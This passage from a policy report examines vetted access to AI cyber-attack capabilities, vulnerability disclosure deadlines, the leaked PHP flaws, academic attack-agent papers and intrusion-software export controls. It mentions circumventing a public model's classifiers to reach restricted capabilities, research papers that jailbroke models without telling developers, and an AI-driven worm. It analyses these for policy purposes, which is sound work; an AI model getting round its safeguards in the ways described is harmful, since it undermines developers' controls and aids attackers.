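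### The case for treating defenders differently

*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, uses the term "differential access" for shaping who gets AI hacking abilities so that defenders benefit most. It proposes that developers promote access to low-risk abilities, manage access to riskier ones and deny access to the riskiest by default. Defenders would have priority even for the riskiest abilities, so that they could prepare before attackers obtained something similar.

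*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) argues that the same question can be harmless or harmful depending on who asks it and why, but that a safety system usually receives only the question, so it blocks some honest users and helps some dishonest ones. Wybitul proposes releasing dual-use answers only to verified users, since verification would supply some of the missing context.

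Vetting can greatly reduce the share of users who are malicious. As a rough example, suppose that one in 1,000 people who want help with exploits is malicious, and that a check approves 90% of honest applicants and 5% of malicious ones. About one in 18,000 approved users would then be malicious, which is lower by a factor of 18, the ratio between the two approval rates. With so few malicious users, a developer can reasonably switch off filters that would interrupt thousands of honest people for each attacker they stop.

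These figures are invented, and the calculation counts people rather than damage, although one malicious user who gets through could attack many targets. The vetting in the example also turns away a tenth of honest defenders. Still, the calculation explains why developers have preferred vetting users to endlessly adjusting classifiers. Better classifiers help, but they can't distinguish an attacker's request from a defender's when the two are identical.

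Another argument for vetted access is that it gives defenders a head start. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards. If the most widely used software is patched before then, attackers with the new models will find less to exploit. The head start helps most with operating systems and browsers, where a small number of organisations can protect billions of machines by issuing an update.

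### Companies that choose which defenders are strong

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes selective access as a new source of power. Security companies used to compete on talent, data and infrastructure, and now they also compete for access to AI developers' best models. Glasswing's launch partners included Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, while rivals outside the programme had to wait for access.

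The developers also sell their own security products. Anthropic has a code scanner that runs on Mythos, and OpenAI offers a product suite called Daybreak. Both companies control whether others may build on the same abilities. Anthropic requires separate approval for each service or product a security firm offers with this access, and does not yet approve any product that lets customers prompt the model. That restriction has a sound safety reason, but a company that sells competing products could also use such rules to hold back competitors, and an outsider would find it hard to tell which reason was behind a decision.

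Published criteria solve only part of the problem. Applicants can now read what evidence each tier needs, whereas in April a company could do little to find out why Anthropic had not chosen it. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days. It can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. IBBIS, which controls the data from the DNA-screening study, goes further by giving reasons for its decisions and letting people dispute them.

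Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually take over large security projects. That would help with the conflict of interest if the body could see the applications and the refusals. For now, the main outside influence is the US government, which takes part in reviews for the highest tier and in June 2026 had Anthropic temporarily suspend Mythos 5 entirely. Neither role does much to reassure a security firm in another country.

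### Small maintainers

O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, accepts that restricted access is a practical response, but objects to how it distributes the burden. Large companies can meet the compliance demands, but the open-source projects their products depend on often cannot, and the maintainers of those projects end up receiving reports from automated tools that other people control.

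The developers have responded mostly with credits. Anthropic's first commitment combined up to $100 million in credits for its own model with $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, so less than 4% of it was cash. In August it added a fund of $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers. OpenAI set aside $10 million in credits in February. Credits pay for finding flaws and drafting patches, but volunteers also need time to review the results. Trail of Bits describes a "firehose" of findings, which overstretched maintainers must sort into real flaws and convincing false positives.

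Access has become easier since April. A lone maintainer can apply for Anthropic's Defense Access with an ordinary paid plan and should hear back in two days. The price of Mythos has dropped from $25 to $8 per million input tokens. Applicants must show a photo ID, which is a small burden for most people but rules out maintainers who contribute under a pseudonym and don't want anyone to know their real name.

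Individuals still cannot apply to either company for its top tier, which allows exploit development. This hardly matters to many maintainers, who only need to know that a flaw is real and how to fix it. It matters more to independent researchers, who find flaws in other people's software and sometimes have to demonstrate an exploit before a company will take the report seriously. DARPA's open systems have an advantage here because users don't need approval, but the systems need a model to run on, and the best models come with conditions.

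### Stolen accounts and copied models

Each new participant adds another place where access could be stolen. Suppose every organisation has a 1% chance per year that an intruder takes over one of its approved accounts, independently of the others. With *n* organisations, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That would be 39% for Glasswing's first 50 participants and 87% for 200. With thousands of participants, theft would be almost certain.

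Both companies have tightened security as they have expanded. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September. Anthropic requires background checks, company-controlled devices and outbound network controls from organisations in its two higher tiers. It has also limited how long access keys (the stored passwords that programs use) remain valid, and from 15 December even Defense Access will not allow long-lived ones. These measures reduce the risk at each organisation but cannot eliminate it.

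A stolen account does far less lasting damage than stolen model weights. Someone using a stolen account has to send every request to the developer's servers, where monitors may notice an unusual pattern, and the developer can close the account. Stolen weights would keep working without any monitoring.

The security of vetted access depends on both the identity checks and the classifiers in front of the public model, Fable 5.2. Fable and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, so someone who defeats Fable's classifiers can reach at least some of the capabilities Anthropic reserves for vetted users, without stealing an account or deceiving a reviewer.

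### Attackers with open-weight models

The security researcher Joshua Saxe has objected that attackers have open-weight models anyway. If so, identity checks mainly inconvenience defenders, because criminals can download a model without being checked.

The strength of this point depends on the gap between gated and open models. In July 2026, the leading US models could turn Chrome flaws into full exploits and Kimi K3 could not, so an attacker limited to K3 lacked a valuable capability. But by September the open model GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits, sooner than Anthropic had forecast in June for rival models in general. One such model is enough for an attacker, even if other open models can't do the same.

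Neither company bases its case for restricted access on keeping attackers out permanently. When OpenAI launched Trusted Access in February, it expected many capable models, including open-weight ones, to become widely available soon, and gave this as a reason to equip defenders first. Saxe's point is then about how quickly defenders can update their systems. A five-month restriction is worthwhile for a browser maker that ships updates every few weeks, but does much less for a hospital with equipment that hasn't been updated in years.

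## What disclosure of software vulnerabilities has shown

Restricting a model gives defenders a head start, but this helps only if someone fixes the flaws before attackers find them too. Disclosure policies, which have been in use for a long time, are meant to get flaws fixed in time, and several studies have measured their effects.

### Publish, wait or keep the flaw secret

Under full disclosure, whoever finds a flaw publishes it at once. Supporters argue that software makers ignore private reports, that attackers may already know about the flaw, and that users who hear of it can at least switch off the affected feature. But every attacker also learns about the flaw before a patch exists.

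Coordinated disclosure, which the DNA-screening team borrowed from software, means telling a product's maker about a flaw before publishing it. In the older version, the maker also chose the publication date. Google's researchers worked that way for more than a decade. But Project Zero (2019), the company's team for finding zero-day vulnerabilities, reported that many fixes took over six months and that some flaws were never fixed. The team therefore gave makers 90 days, then published the details with or without a patch. When Google (2015) extended the deadline to the rest of the company, it argued that attackers invested considerably more in finding flaws than defenders did, so a flaw in a prominent product was "often already known by advanced and stealthy actors".

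Of the 1,927 flaws that fell under Project Zero's disclosure policy between February 2015 and July 2025, software makers fixed 1,629 within the 90-day deadline and another 238 during a 14-day grace period. Project Zero published the other 60 without a patch. It considers the harm from doing so small, because a typical report covers one step of a longer attack, and anyone able to build the remaining steps could have found a different flaw to start from. That argument was reasonable when the remaining steps took a skilled person a long time, but it is less reassuring now that AI agents can do much of the work.

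Governments sometimes keep a software flaw secret so that their intelligence agencies, police or armed forces can use it. Reporting the flaw would protect the public but end its value for spying. US officials weigh these interests in a review called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The case for keeping a flaw secret depends on nobody else finding or stealing it. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a Windows exploit stolen from the National Security Agency, and within three months the worms WannaCry and NotPetya had used it to cause damage around the world. Microsoft had released a patch before the leak, but many organisations had not installed it.

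### Patches and attacks after publication

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) tested the claim that publicity makes companies act. They combined records from CERT, a US centre that coordinates disclosure, with records from SecurityFocus, a public site that listed flaws. At any given moment, a software maker that had not yet released a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so if the flaw was public. Open-source projects released patches faster than makers of closed software, and severe flaws were patched sooner. Flaws were not made public at random, so part of the difference may come from the flaws themselves, but a second dataset gave consistent results.

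Publication also informs attackers. In *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume*, Ransbotham and Mitra (2011) analysed security alerts from 960 clients of a US security company. When finders published a flaw immediately, attacks started spreading sooner and reached slightly more of the target systems, but the total volume of attacks was slightly lower. The volume may have been lower because defenders also reacted sooner, which made the flaw less worth attacking.

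In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) searched records of files downloaded to 11 million computers for malicious files that had exploited a flaw before anyone published it (a zero-day attack). They found 18 such flaws, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks. These attacks lasted 312 days on average, so secrecy had not protected the victims. After publication, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000.

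That increase doesn't necessarily contradict Ransbotham and Mitra's finding, because the two studies made different comparisons. Ransbotham and Mitra compared flaws published immediately with flaws published after some coordination. Bilge and Dumitras followed the same flaws from secrecy to publication, as attacks spread from a few careful attackers to many others. An enormous rise from a handful of targeted attacks doesn't show that publishing later would have prevented the rise, because it might only have delayed it.

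Overall, the studies favour publication with some delay. Software makers patch faster under public pressure, and a short delay spares users a period when attackers have the details and nobody has a fix. But all the data are at least 14 years old, from a time when turning a published flaw into an attack took substantial effort.

### How often two people find the same flaw

Delaying disclosure of a flaw is riskier the more often someone else finds the same flaw. Two studies from 2017 gave very different estimates of how often this happens. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart of the research organisation RAND studied about 200 exploits and the flaws behind them, from a private collection covering 2002 to 2016. They estimated that outsiders would find and publish about 5.7% of the flaws in such a stockpile within a year. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris examined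 more than 4,300 flaws in products such as Chrome, Firefox and Android, and estimated a yearly rediscovery rate of roughly 15 to 20%.

The RAND figure leaves out anyone who found a flaw and kept quiet, including criminals and other governments, so it is probably too low. Herr and colleagues worked from bug reports on popular products that many people search at once, often for rewards. Their figure is therefore probably too high for obscure software, and perhaps for the carefully chosen flaws in a government's stockpile.

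If a second discovery is equally likely at any time of the year, a yearly rediscovery rate of *r* means a 1 − (1 − *r*)^(90/365) chance of one within 90 days. That chance is about 1.4% at RAND's rate of 5.7%, and about 4 to 5% at rates of 15 to 20%. On those numbers, a 90-day wait is fairly safe for any single flaw.

But rediscovery probably doesn't happen at a steady rate. Herr and colleagues found that 20% of Android flaws had a second finder within 90 days, and the share barely rose after that. Second discoveries cluster soon after the first, perhaps because several people examine the same new code or try the same new technique. For Android, the risk of rediscovery within 90 days was about four times what the yearly rate would suggest if spread evenly.

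AI search may raise the rate at which flaws are rediscovered, because it increases both the number of people searching and the share of flaws each can find. If a program has *N* flaws and a second searcher finds *k* of them at random, the chance that a particular flaw is among them is *k*/*N*. In a program with 1,000 flaws, someone who finds 50 has a 5% chance of finding the one a researcher is keeping quiet about, and someone with a better tool who finds 500 has a 50% chance. People who run similar models on the same popular programs will also tend to find the same flaws, which would produce more overlap than random searches. The main reason for doubt is that *N* may be far larger than anyone supposed, in which case overlap could stay low for some time.

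Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that rediscovery is already rising, but gives no rate. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a case that fits this trend. In the spring of 2026, a researcher negotiated a five-day embargo (an agreement not to disclose the flaw until a set date) with Linux distributors, but others who had independently found the flaw broke the embargo within hours.

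### More reports and shorter deadlines

Even a low rate of rediscovery matters when many flaws are unpatched. According to the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026), more than 99% of the flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched when Anthropic announced the model in April. If defenders hold 10,000 flaws for 90 days, other people would find about 140 of them in that time at RAND's rate, and 400 to 500 at the higher rates.

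The number of reports has also grown faster than the number of people who can read them. Silvanovich (2026) explains in *Policy and Disclosure* that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year. A small group of volunteers and contractors handles security for the programming language PHP. A team member tries to reproduce each reported problem before giving a verdict, Daubois (2026) writes in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*. Barron (2026) writes in *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team* that the PHP Foundation hired another person temporarily when AI tools brought an influx of reports, many of them about bugs that were worth fixing but were not vulnerabilities.

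Project Zero and Anthropic both changed their policies in November 2026.

| Policy | Deadline after the report | Extra wait after a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | 90 days | 30 days |
| Project Zero, from 13 November 2026 | 90 days | None |
| Project Zero, from 2 February 2027 | 60 days | None |
| Project Zero, from 3 January 2028 | 30 days | None |
| Anthropic, until the end of 2026 | 90 days | 45 days |
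| Anthropic, from 1 January 2027 | 30 days for serious flaws, 45 for others | 30 days |

The extra wait was meant to give users time to install a patch before the details came out. Project Zero dropped it because attackers can study the patch. Silvanovich now considers zero a reasonable, though imperfect, estimate of the time between a patch and an exploit. In the test that The Decoder reported, AI produced an exploit from a patch in 30 minutes, a task that used to take experienced engineers days. Anthropic still waits 30 days. The wait may hold back less capable attackers, but it also keeps useful details from defenders who want to check whether they are exposed.

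Anthropic's policy also sets a shorter deadline for serious flaws, while Project Zero's uses a single deadline because a flaw's severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find it. Expected damage depends on severity as well as the chance of discovery, so Anthropic's approach makes better use of a maintainer's limited time. Project Zero's approach is easier to automate. The team has also stopped making its deadline depend on whether a maker has fixed the flaw, because negotiating that point for every report was becoming unmanageable.

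Whether shorter deadlines help users depends on how much rediscovery has increased. At RAND's rate, cutting the deadline from 90 days to 30 would prevent about one rediscovery per 100 flaws. That is a small benefit, given that about 15 of every 100 flaws in Project Zero's records missed the 90-day deadline and many more would presumably miss a 30-day one. If AI has instead made rediscovery ten times as frequent as the top of Herr and colleagues' range implies, the risk would be about 42% over 90 days and 17% over 30, and the shorter deadline would prevent 25 rediscoveries per 100 flaws. Neither organisation has published how much rediscovery has increased, although both are well placed to estimate it from duplicate reports.

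The software makers that Project Zero consulted warned that abruptly shortening its disclosure deadline would expose unfixed flaws to attackers. They also worried that makers would have to fix the flaws Project Zero reported before worse ones that had no deadline, and that makers would give up on deadlines they could not meet. Project Zero is therefore shortening its deadline in steps. Anthropic will negotiate a longer deadline where a quick fix is impossible, for instance in critical infrastructure. It also tries to send a patch or workaround with each report, and exempts AI findings that no human has reviewed from its deadline.

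### The leaked PHP flaws

Two critical flaws in PHP were a public test of coordinated disclosure in October 2026. They could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in, and PHP runs on more than 70% of websites by some estimates.

One of the flaws dated back to a 2024 security audit. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that PHP's security team made decisions by consensus and could not agree on a fix. Some options would have broken existing software, and nobody then knew how to use the flaw to take over a server, so the work stalled and restarted for months. A deadline might have forced the team to decide, but the decision might not have been a good one.

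Fixing two flaws in PHP became urgent in August 2026, when the security company Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to find one of them. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* reports that another company, Wiz, independently found both. PHP's maintainers then prepared fixes while OpenAI, Cloudflare and others prepared protections. They planned to publish everything on 22 October.

The PHP flaws stayed secret for about two months, but word got out two days early. On 20 October an anonymous post appeared on the forum Hacker News, followed by screenshots of an exploit tool. A security company that knew the agreed date then confirmed publicly that the flaws were real, and PHP brought its release forward by a day. Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, writes that the rumours were right about the severity but wrong about most of the details, and did not tell defenders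 about the temporary measure that would have helped.

At least one company, the software package distributor Chainguard, also released fixes before the embargo ended. Its chief executive defended this by pointing to reports that attackers were already exploiting the flaws. In *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, Barnes (2026) argues that those reports do not withstand scrutiny. An early fix protects the distributor's customers but can expose everyone else, because attackers can now use AI to work out the flaw from the patch.

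Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October. It is less clear how much damage attacks caused. By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported no known mass exploitation. On 4 November, Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, described an exploit that "ravages servers". Two weeks later PHP patched seven more critical flaws, and Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, reports that one of them came from an incomplete fix in October. The maintainers had had two months to prepare the October fix, which is a reason to worry about the quality of patches written in 30 days.

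*AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) summarises a procedure that OpenAI has since proposed for flaws that affect many products at once. Maintainers and researchers first confirm the flaw, write a fix, and use AI models to look for ways around it. They then give advance notice to organisations that can protect many users, such as hosting companies, and then to governments. Once the plans are settled, they tell a wider group of operators, and they publish guidance after the patch is released. Maintainers decide who gets early notice, and each organisation receives only the details it needs to do its job.

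Project Zero, by contrast, has long refused by default to share reports with third parties, because it has seen such sharing lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent choices about whom to include. The PHP leak in October supports that caution, since a few people who did not keep to the agreement were enough to break it. But no single company can update most of the world's websites, so hosting and security firms needed time to prepare, and telling them carried an unavoidable risk. Writing for Red Hat, a Linux distributor, Fox (2026) argues in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* that the speed of AI does not remove the need for a process based on people and trust.

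### A government clearinghouse

A US executive order of 2 June 2026 provided for a clearinghouse where government agencies share information about vulnerabilities. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic commits to taking part.

A clearinghouse could reduce duplicated work and measure rediscovery. If several AI developers submitted the flaws they found, officials could record how often two submissions matched and how much time passed between them. These data would be a much better basis for disclosure deadlines than two studies from 2017.

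The arrangement also creates a central list of unpatched flaws, which is worth stealing. The government receiving the reports keeps some flaws for its own use, so software makers and foreign governments will want to know whether an intelligence agency may exploit a flaw that a company submitted for repair. A published rule against this, with figures on how many flaws the government passed on to software makers and how quickly, would address much of the concern.

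### Warning of a weakness without naming it

In *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026), each company reported that, while testing unreleased models, it had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They withheld almost all details, including the algorithms affected and their methods, and said the public was in no immediate danger. The newer US standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, are not affected, and both companies now plan to adopt them in the first half of 2027.

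Outsiders have some reason to believe the claim. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency considers the discovery valid and says it concerns algorithms now in use. Three days before the agency's statement, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to the newer standards.

Project Zero's reporting policy is a partial precedent. The team began telling the public that it had reported a flaw within about a week of doing so, naming the product but giving no technical details (Willis, 2025). The aim was to alert companies that build on other companies' software and would later have to pass on the fix. Willis argued that this would not help attackers, since everyone knows that complex software has flaws.

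That argument is weaker for cryptography. The internet depends on a small number of algorithms that experts have studied for decades, so attackers who hear that one of them has a weakness learn that a search is worthwhile. Withholding the algorithm's name makes the search harder, but it also prevents defenders from replacing the algorithm before attackers find the weakness. If two companies found weaknesses separately, others with comparable models may do so too.

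There was still a good case for a warning. Replacing cryptography takes years, so users need to start before the details are public. No later update can protect messages that an attacker has already recorded in encrypted form. In November, by contrast, Anthropic published a new attack on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to resist quantum computers. The attack needs a quantum computer, and *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (Cryptography Incident Review Group, 2026) found that it does not break the current US standards. Keeping the attack secret would have protected few people, and publishing it let other cryptographers check the work.

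### Research papers that come with an attacker

Academic researchers also build AI agents that carry out attacks, usually to show what is possible or to make security testing cheaper. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) audited 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 whose main contribution was such an agent. Of these, 35 came from a database of published research and 19 from following citations to two early papers. Happe and Cito scored each paper for what it reported about ethics. Two AI models also scored the papers, and the researchers reviewed every disagreement.

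| What the paper reported about release | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Source code published | 21 | 39% |
| Attack prompts published, but not the full code | 6 | 11% |
| Code withheld or access restricted for security reasons | 4 | 7% |
| Nothing | 23 | 43% |

At least 21 of these attack agents are therefore public. The number may be higher, because some of the 23 teams that said nothing may have posted their code elsewhere.

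Happe and Cito found that 57% of the papers acknowledged that someone could misuse the agent, but only 15% reported a concrete measure against it. 91% described how the researchers protected their own experiment, for example by isolating the test network. In nine papers, researchers got around a model's safeguards, and none of these papers mentioned telling the model's developer. In the only paper that found an ordinary software flaw, the researchers reported it to the maker. Coordinated disclosure seems not to have become normal for jailbreaks in this field, though the audit may have missed precautions that researchers took but didn't report.

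For 2026, six major security conferences reserved the right to reject papers that fail their ethics requirements. USENIX Security requires researchers to describe their safeguards or list the risks they have not addressed. Most of the papers in the audit predate these rules.

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, were much more cautious. They built a worm (a program that copies itself between machines) that used an AI model to choose its attacks. They kept it inside an isolated network and left out features that would have made it harder to detect. Before publishing, they consulted several offices at their university and informed Canadian government bodies.

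The paper opens by discussing misuse and omits parts of the worm's design. Only the research team can use the code and experimental data, although the university is preparing a process for vetted researchers to apply for access. The team plans to publish the test environment and its containment practices. This division is sensible because other researchers can use the environment to test defences without having the worm.

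The restrictions mean that readers have to take much of the result on trust, because the team released the paper before peer review was finished and before any outsider could apply for the code. Guan and colleagues considered this when choosing what to remove, and tried to leave enough for others to understand the threat. The people they informed could prepare for such a worm, but no software maker could issue a patch against the general idea of one.

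### Where a skill differs from a flaw

Disclosure norms work for software because a flaw is in a specific piece of code, and someone is usually responsible for that code. Once they have fixed the flaw and users have installed the patch, publishing it does limited harm and teaches other programmers what to avoid. The DNA-screening study could follow this model because there were specific tools to update. But a model's general ability to attack software is spread across its weights, and no patch can remove it without also removing the ability to program. Even if such a patch existed, the developer of an open-weight model could not make users install it.

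Jailbreaks can be only partly patched. The developer of a closed model can train its classifiers to block a newly reported method, and Anthropic and its partners have proposed a scale for judging how urgent each report is. But Anthropic says software flaws are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks. Blocking one wording or technique leaves the model's underlying ability in place, so a different one may still work.

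Unlike a published exploit, a published attack agent can become more effective over time, because anyone can connect the old code to a newer model. Happe and colleagues report that one research agent's success rate rose by a factor of 16 to 25 with the models released around November 2025. A team that released its code when the agent mostly failed had therefore, in effect, also released the later version that worked. In the audit, only two of the 54 papers included a warning that better models would make their agent easier to misuse.

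Disclosure deadlines have no equivalent for attack skills either, because a 90-day limit works by putting pressure on a software maker who can fix the flaw, and nobody can fix a skill by a given date. Withholding a skill still gains time, but the five-month gap between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 shows that other developers acquire it much faster than the 2017 studies would suggest for a single flaw.

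## Export controls on intrusion software, 2013 to 2022

Governments can also slow the spread of attack knowledge through export controls, which require a licence to send it abroad. The exporter's government can grant or refuse the licence. In 2013 a group of states agreed to control spyware this way, and security researchers soon complained that the wording covered much of their own work.

### The spyware sales behind the controls

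The group was the Wassenaar Arrangement. Its members, 41 states at the time, keep common lists of weapons and of dual-use goods, which in export law are goods with both civilian and military uses. They include the United States, Russia and nearly every EU country, but not China or Israel. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019), in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*, explain that the members of its Cold War predecessor could review and veto each other's exports. Wassenaar is voluntary, and its members have no such power. Each state writes the agreed lists into its own law and decides alone whom to license.

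*Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) traces the 2013 controls to the Arab Spring, which revealed that repressive governments were using Western spyware against dissidents. Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026) recounts several of the cases. Researchers found signs that governments in Egypt, Bahrain, Turkmenistan and Myanmar were using FinFisher, a Gamma International program that copies messages from phones and records calls. Gamma denied that the software was FinFisher. The United Arab Emirates used FinFisher and a rival product from the Italian company Hacking Team against the activist Ahmed Mansoor, who is now serving a 15-year sentence. French prosecutors later pursued executives of a third company, Amesys, over sales to Libya and Egypt. The executives deny the charges.

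Privacy International and other campaigners pressed the British government to act. Britain and France then negotiated two additions to the Wassenaar list, one for intrusion software and one for systems that monitor internet traffic across a whole city or country. The second caused far less argument.

### Controlling the tools but not the malware

To count as intrusion software, software must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection or to defeat a computer's protections. It must also either extract or alter data, or change a program's normal execution path so that the program runs instructions from outside. An exploit that evades antivirus software and takes over a machine meets both conditions.

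The control covered systems and software for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, and the technology (broadly, the technical know-how) for developing intrusion software, but not intrusion software itself. The people who negotiated the text told Just Security, a legal website, that they wanted to curb the trade in commercial spyware systems like FinFisher and leave researchers free to exchange exploits and rootkits (programs that hide an intruder's presence). This was a serious attempt to protect research, and the distinction had a real basis, since a commercial spyware system takes far more work to build than a single exploit.

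The controls could require a licence for material that helps defenders stop malware. Suppose an analyst in Boston takes apart a new piece of malware and wants to send the results to a colleague in Berlin. The analyst can send the sample without a licence because the controls don't cover intrusion software itself. But if the analyst's notes explain how the exploit gets past the computer's protections in enough detail for someone to rebuild it, they may count as technology for developing intrusion software and need a licence. The analyst may also have written a script that produces variants of the malware, to check whether antivirus products catch them. That script might need a licence too, because the control covers software that generates intrusion software.

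In *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software … Put Security Research and Defense At Risk* (2014), Bratus, Capelis and colleagues considered this the central flaw. Security researchers, they argued, now make progress by exchanging methods and tools rather than samples. These methods and tools find flaws and generate exploits automatically, so that maintainers know which flaws to fix first, and the list controlled exactly these items.

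They also argued that the definition was too broad, because defensive software often changes the normal path of a program. Their main example was Detours, a Microsoft library that programmers use to patch and monitor software while it runs. Another was BlackICE, an early personal firewall that installed itself by altering how Windows ran. These examples focus on the second condition, which makes them weaker than they look. A licensing official could reply that Microsoft did not specially design Detours to avoid detection or defeat protections. But a small company would need a lawyer to be confident of that answer, and the legal cost could discourage it.

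Bratus and colleagues proposed controlling "exfiltration software" instead, which they defined as software designed to send out data without the informed permission of the data's creator or the computer's user or administrator. Spyware must send data back to be useful to police, but an exploit that only demonstrates a flaw sends none, so the proposal would have freed most research from control. It would also have missed tools built to break in or destroy data without copying any. Another weakness is that the definition depends on permission, which nobody can determine from the code.

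### The US draft of 2015

The EU put intrusion software on its own control list in 2015. In May of that year the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published a draft rule, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), that went further than Wassenaar required. It proposed requiring a licence for exports to every destination except Canada. It named penetration-testing products as controlled items and counted unpublished research on vulnerabilities and how to exploit them as controlled technology. Under the draft, officials would normally refuse a licence for any product with rootkit or zero-day capabilities, and they could demand parts of an applicant's source code.

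The bureau expected to issue broad licences to some kinds of customer, and it promised favourable treatment for US companies' subsidiaries in most countries and for the governments of four close allies. But it removed the standing exceptions that had covered many security products and offered none for research. Under US law, giving controlled information to a foreign colleague can count as an export even within the same office, so the analyst in Boston might have needed a licence before explaining the malware to a foreign co-worker.

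The bureau asked the public whether the draft would harm legitimate research, and received almost 300 comments. Many commenters said that the controls described the wrong things, burdened ordinary business and could cripple research. The security software companies Symantec and FireEye objected that the definition covered products that protect a computer by hooking into its programs. According to Hinck, the bureau tried to clarify the draft with a list of questions and answers, but this left the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, more confused. A House committee also criticised the department.

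Some supporters of the controls shared these worries. In *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements*, the human-rights group Privacy International urged people to submit comments because the draft lacked strong and clear protections for research. Much of the anger was about choices the US government had made on its own and could have reversed without going back to Wassenaar.

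In March 2016 the commerce secretary, Penny Pritzker, wrote that the United States would try to remove the intrusion software controls from the Wassenaar Arrangement altogether. That December the other 40 members would not agree even to narrow them. Members of both parties in Congress pressed the new administration to try again, and in December 2017 it secured narrower wording.

### The 2017 exemptions and the US rule

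The most important change was an exemption for technology that people exchange for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response. Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to, or analysing it with, those responsible for getting it fixed. Cyber incident response means exchanging necessary information about an attack with those responsible for dealing with it. Members also exempted ordinary software updates. They changed the vague "operation" of, and "communication with", intrusion software to "command and control", which describes a spyware operator's console better than it describes most defensive products.

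Grooten (2017) wrote in *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* that the exemptions removed the biggest concern. Many of the people who report flaws or help shut down botnets (networks of hijacked computers) are individuals or small companies with no time for export paperwork. Hinck was more cautious because the definition of intrusion software was as broad as before and the exemptions did not cover tools that served other legitimate purposes.

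The United States took more than four years after that to put the controls into force. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) set out the rule in October 2021, and it took effect in March 2022. The rule includes a licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which lets exporters send controlled items to most destinations without applying for a licence. The table shows how the rule would apply to the analyst's unpublished notes, assuming they are detailed enough to count as controlled technology and no other sanctions apply.

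| Who receives the notes, and why | 2015 draft | Since March 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| The German maker of the attacked software, to fix the flaw | Licence | No licence |
| A private researcher in Germany, for general study | Licence | No licence |
| A bank in China, to test its own systems | Licence | No licence |
| A private researcher in China, for general study | Licence | Licence |
| A government laboratory in China, for general study | Licence | Licence |

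The bank fares better than the researcher because ACE favours banks, insurers, hospitals and subsidiaries of US companies, even in otherwise restricted countries. None of these exporters may use the exception if they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the item on a computer without its owner's permission. eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, as in force in August 2026, keeps this structure.

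Many analysts would not need the exception either. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) explains that the control does not apply to descriptions of attackers' tactics, lists of vulnerable products, warnings to victims or anything published. It also leaves out services, so a tester in the United States who runs an attack tool from a US server against a client abroad exports nothing. This helps honest testers, but a company that hacks for foreign customers could use the same gap. A similar gap may exist for AI models that people abroad use through a company's servers.

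The rules are stricter for the analyst's script than for the notes. Notes shared for disclosure or incident response are outside the control, whoever receives them. The script is software, so those purposes only make ACE available, and ACE generally excludes governments on the restricted lists. A US company helping a government agency in one of those countries clean up after an attack might therefore be able to explain the malware without a licence but need one to share the script.

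Exporters using ACE also need to know whether a recipient has government ties. A telecoms company counts as a government user if a state controls 25% of its voting shares. One commenter warned that exporters would have to check researchers' government ties before talking to them, which would discourage cooperation with bug bounty hunters, who earn rewards for reporting flaws. In the final rule, published in the Federal Register (2022), the bureau agreed that some checks would be necessary but kept the requirement because a restricted government could otherwise obtain the tools through a contractor. The bureau also closed a loophole that would have let exporters avoid the ban on unauthorised use by adding encryption to a tool, which put the tool in a different legal category.

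### The EU's human-rights test

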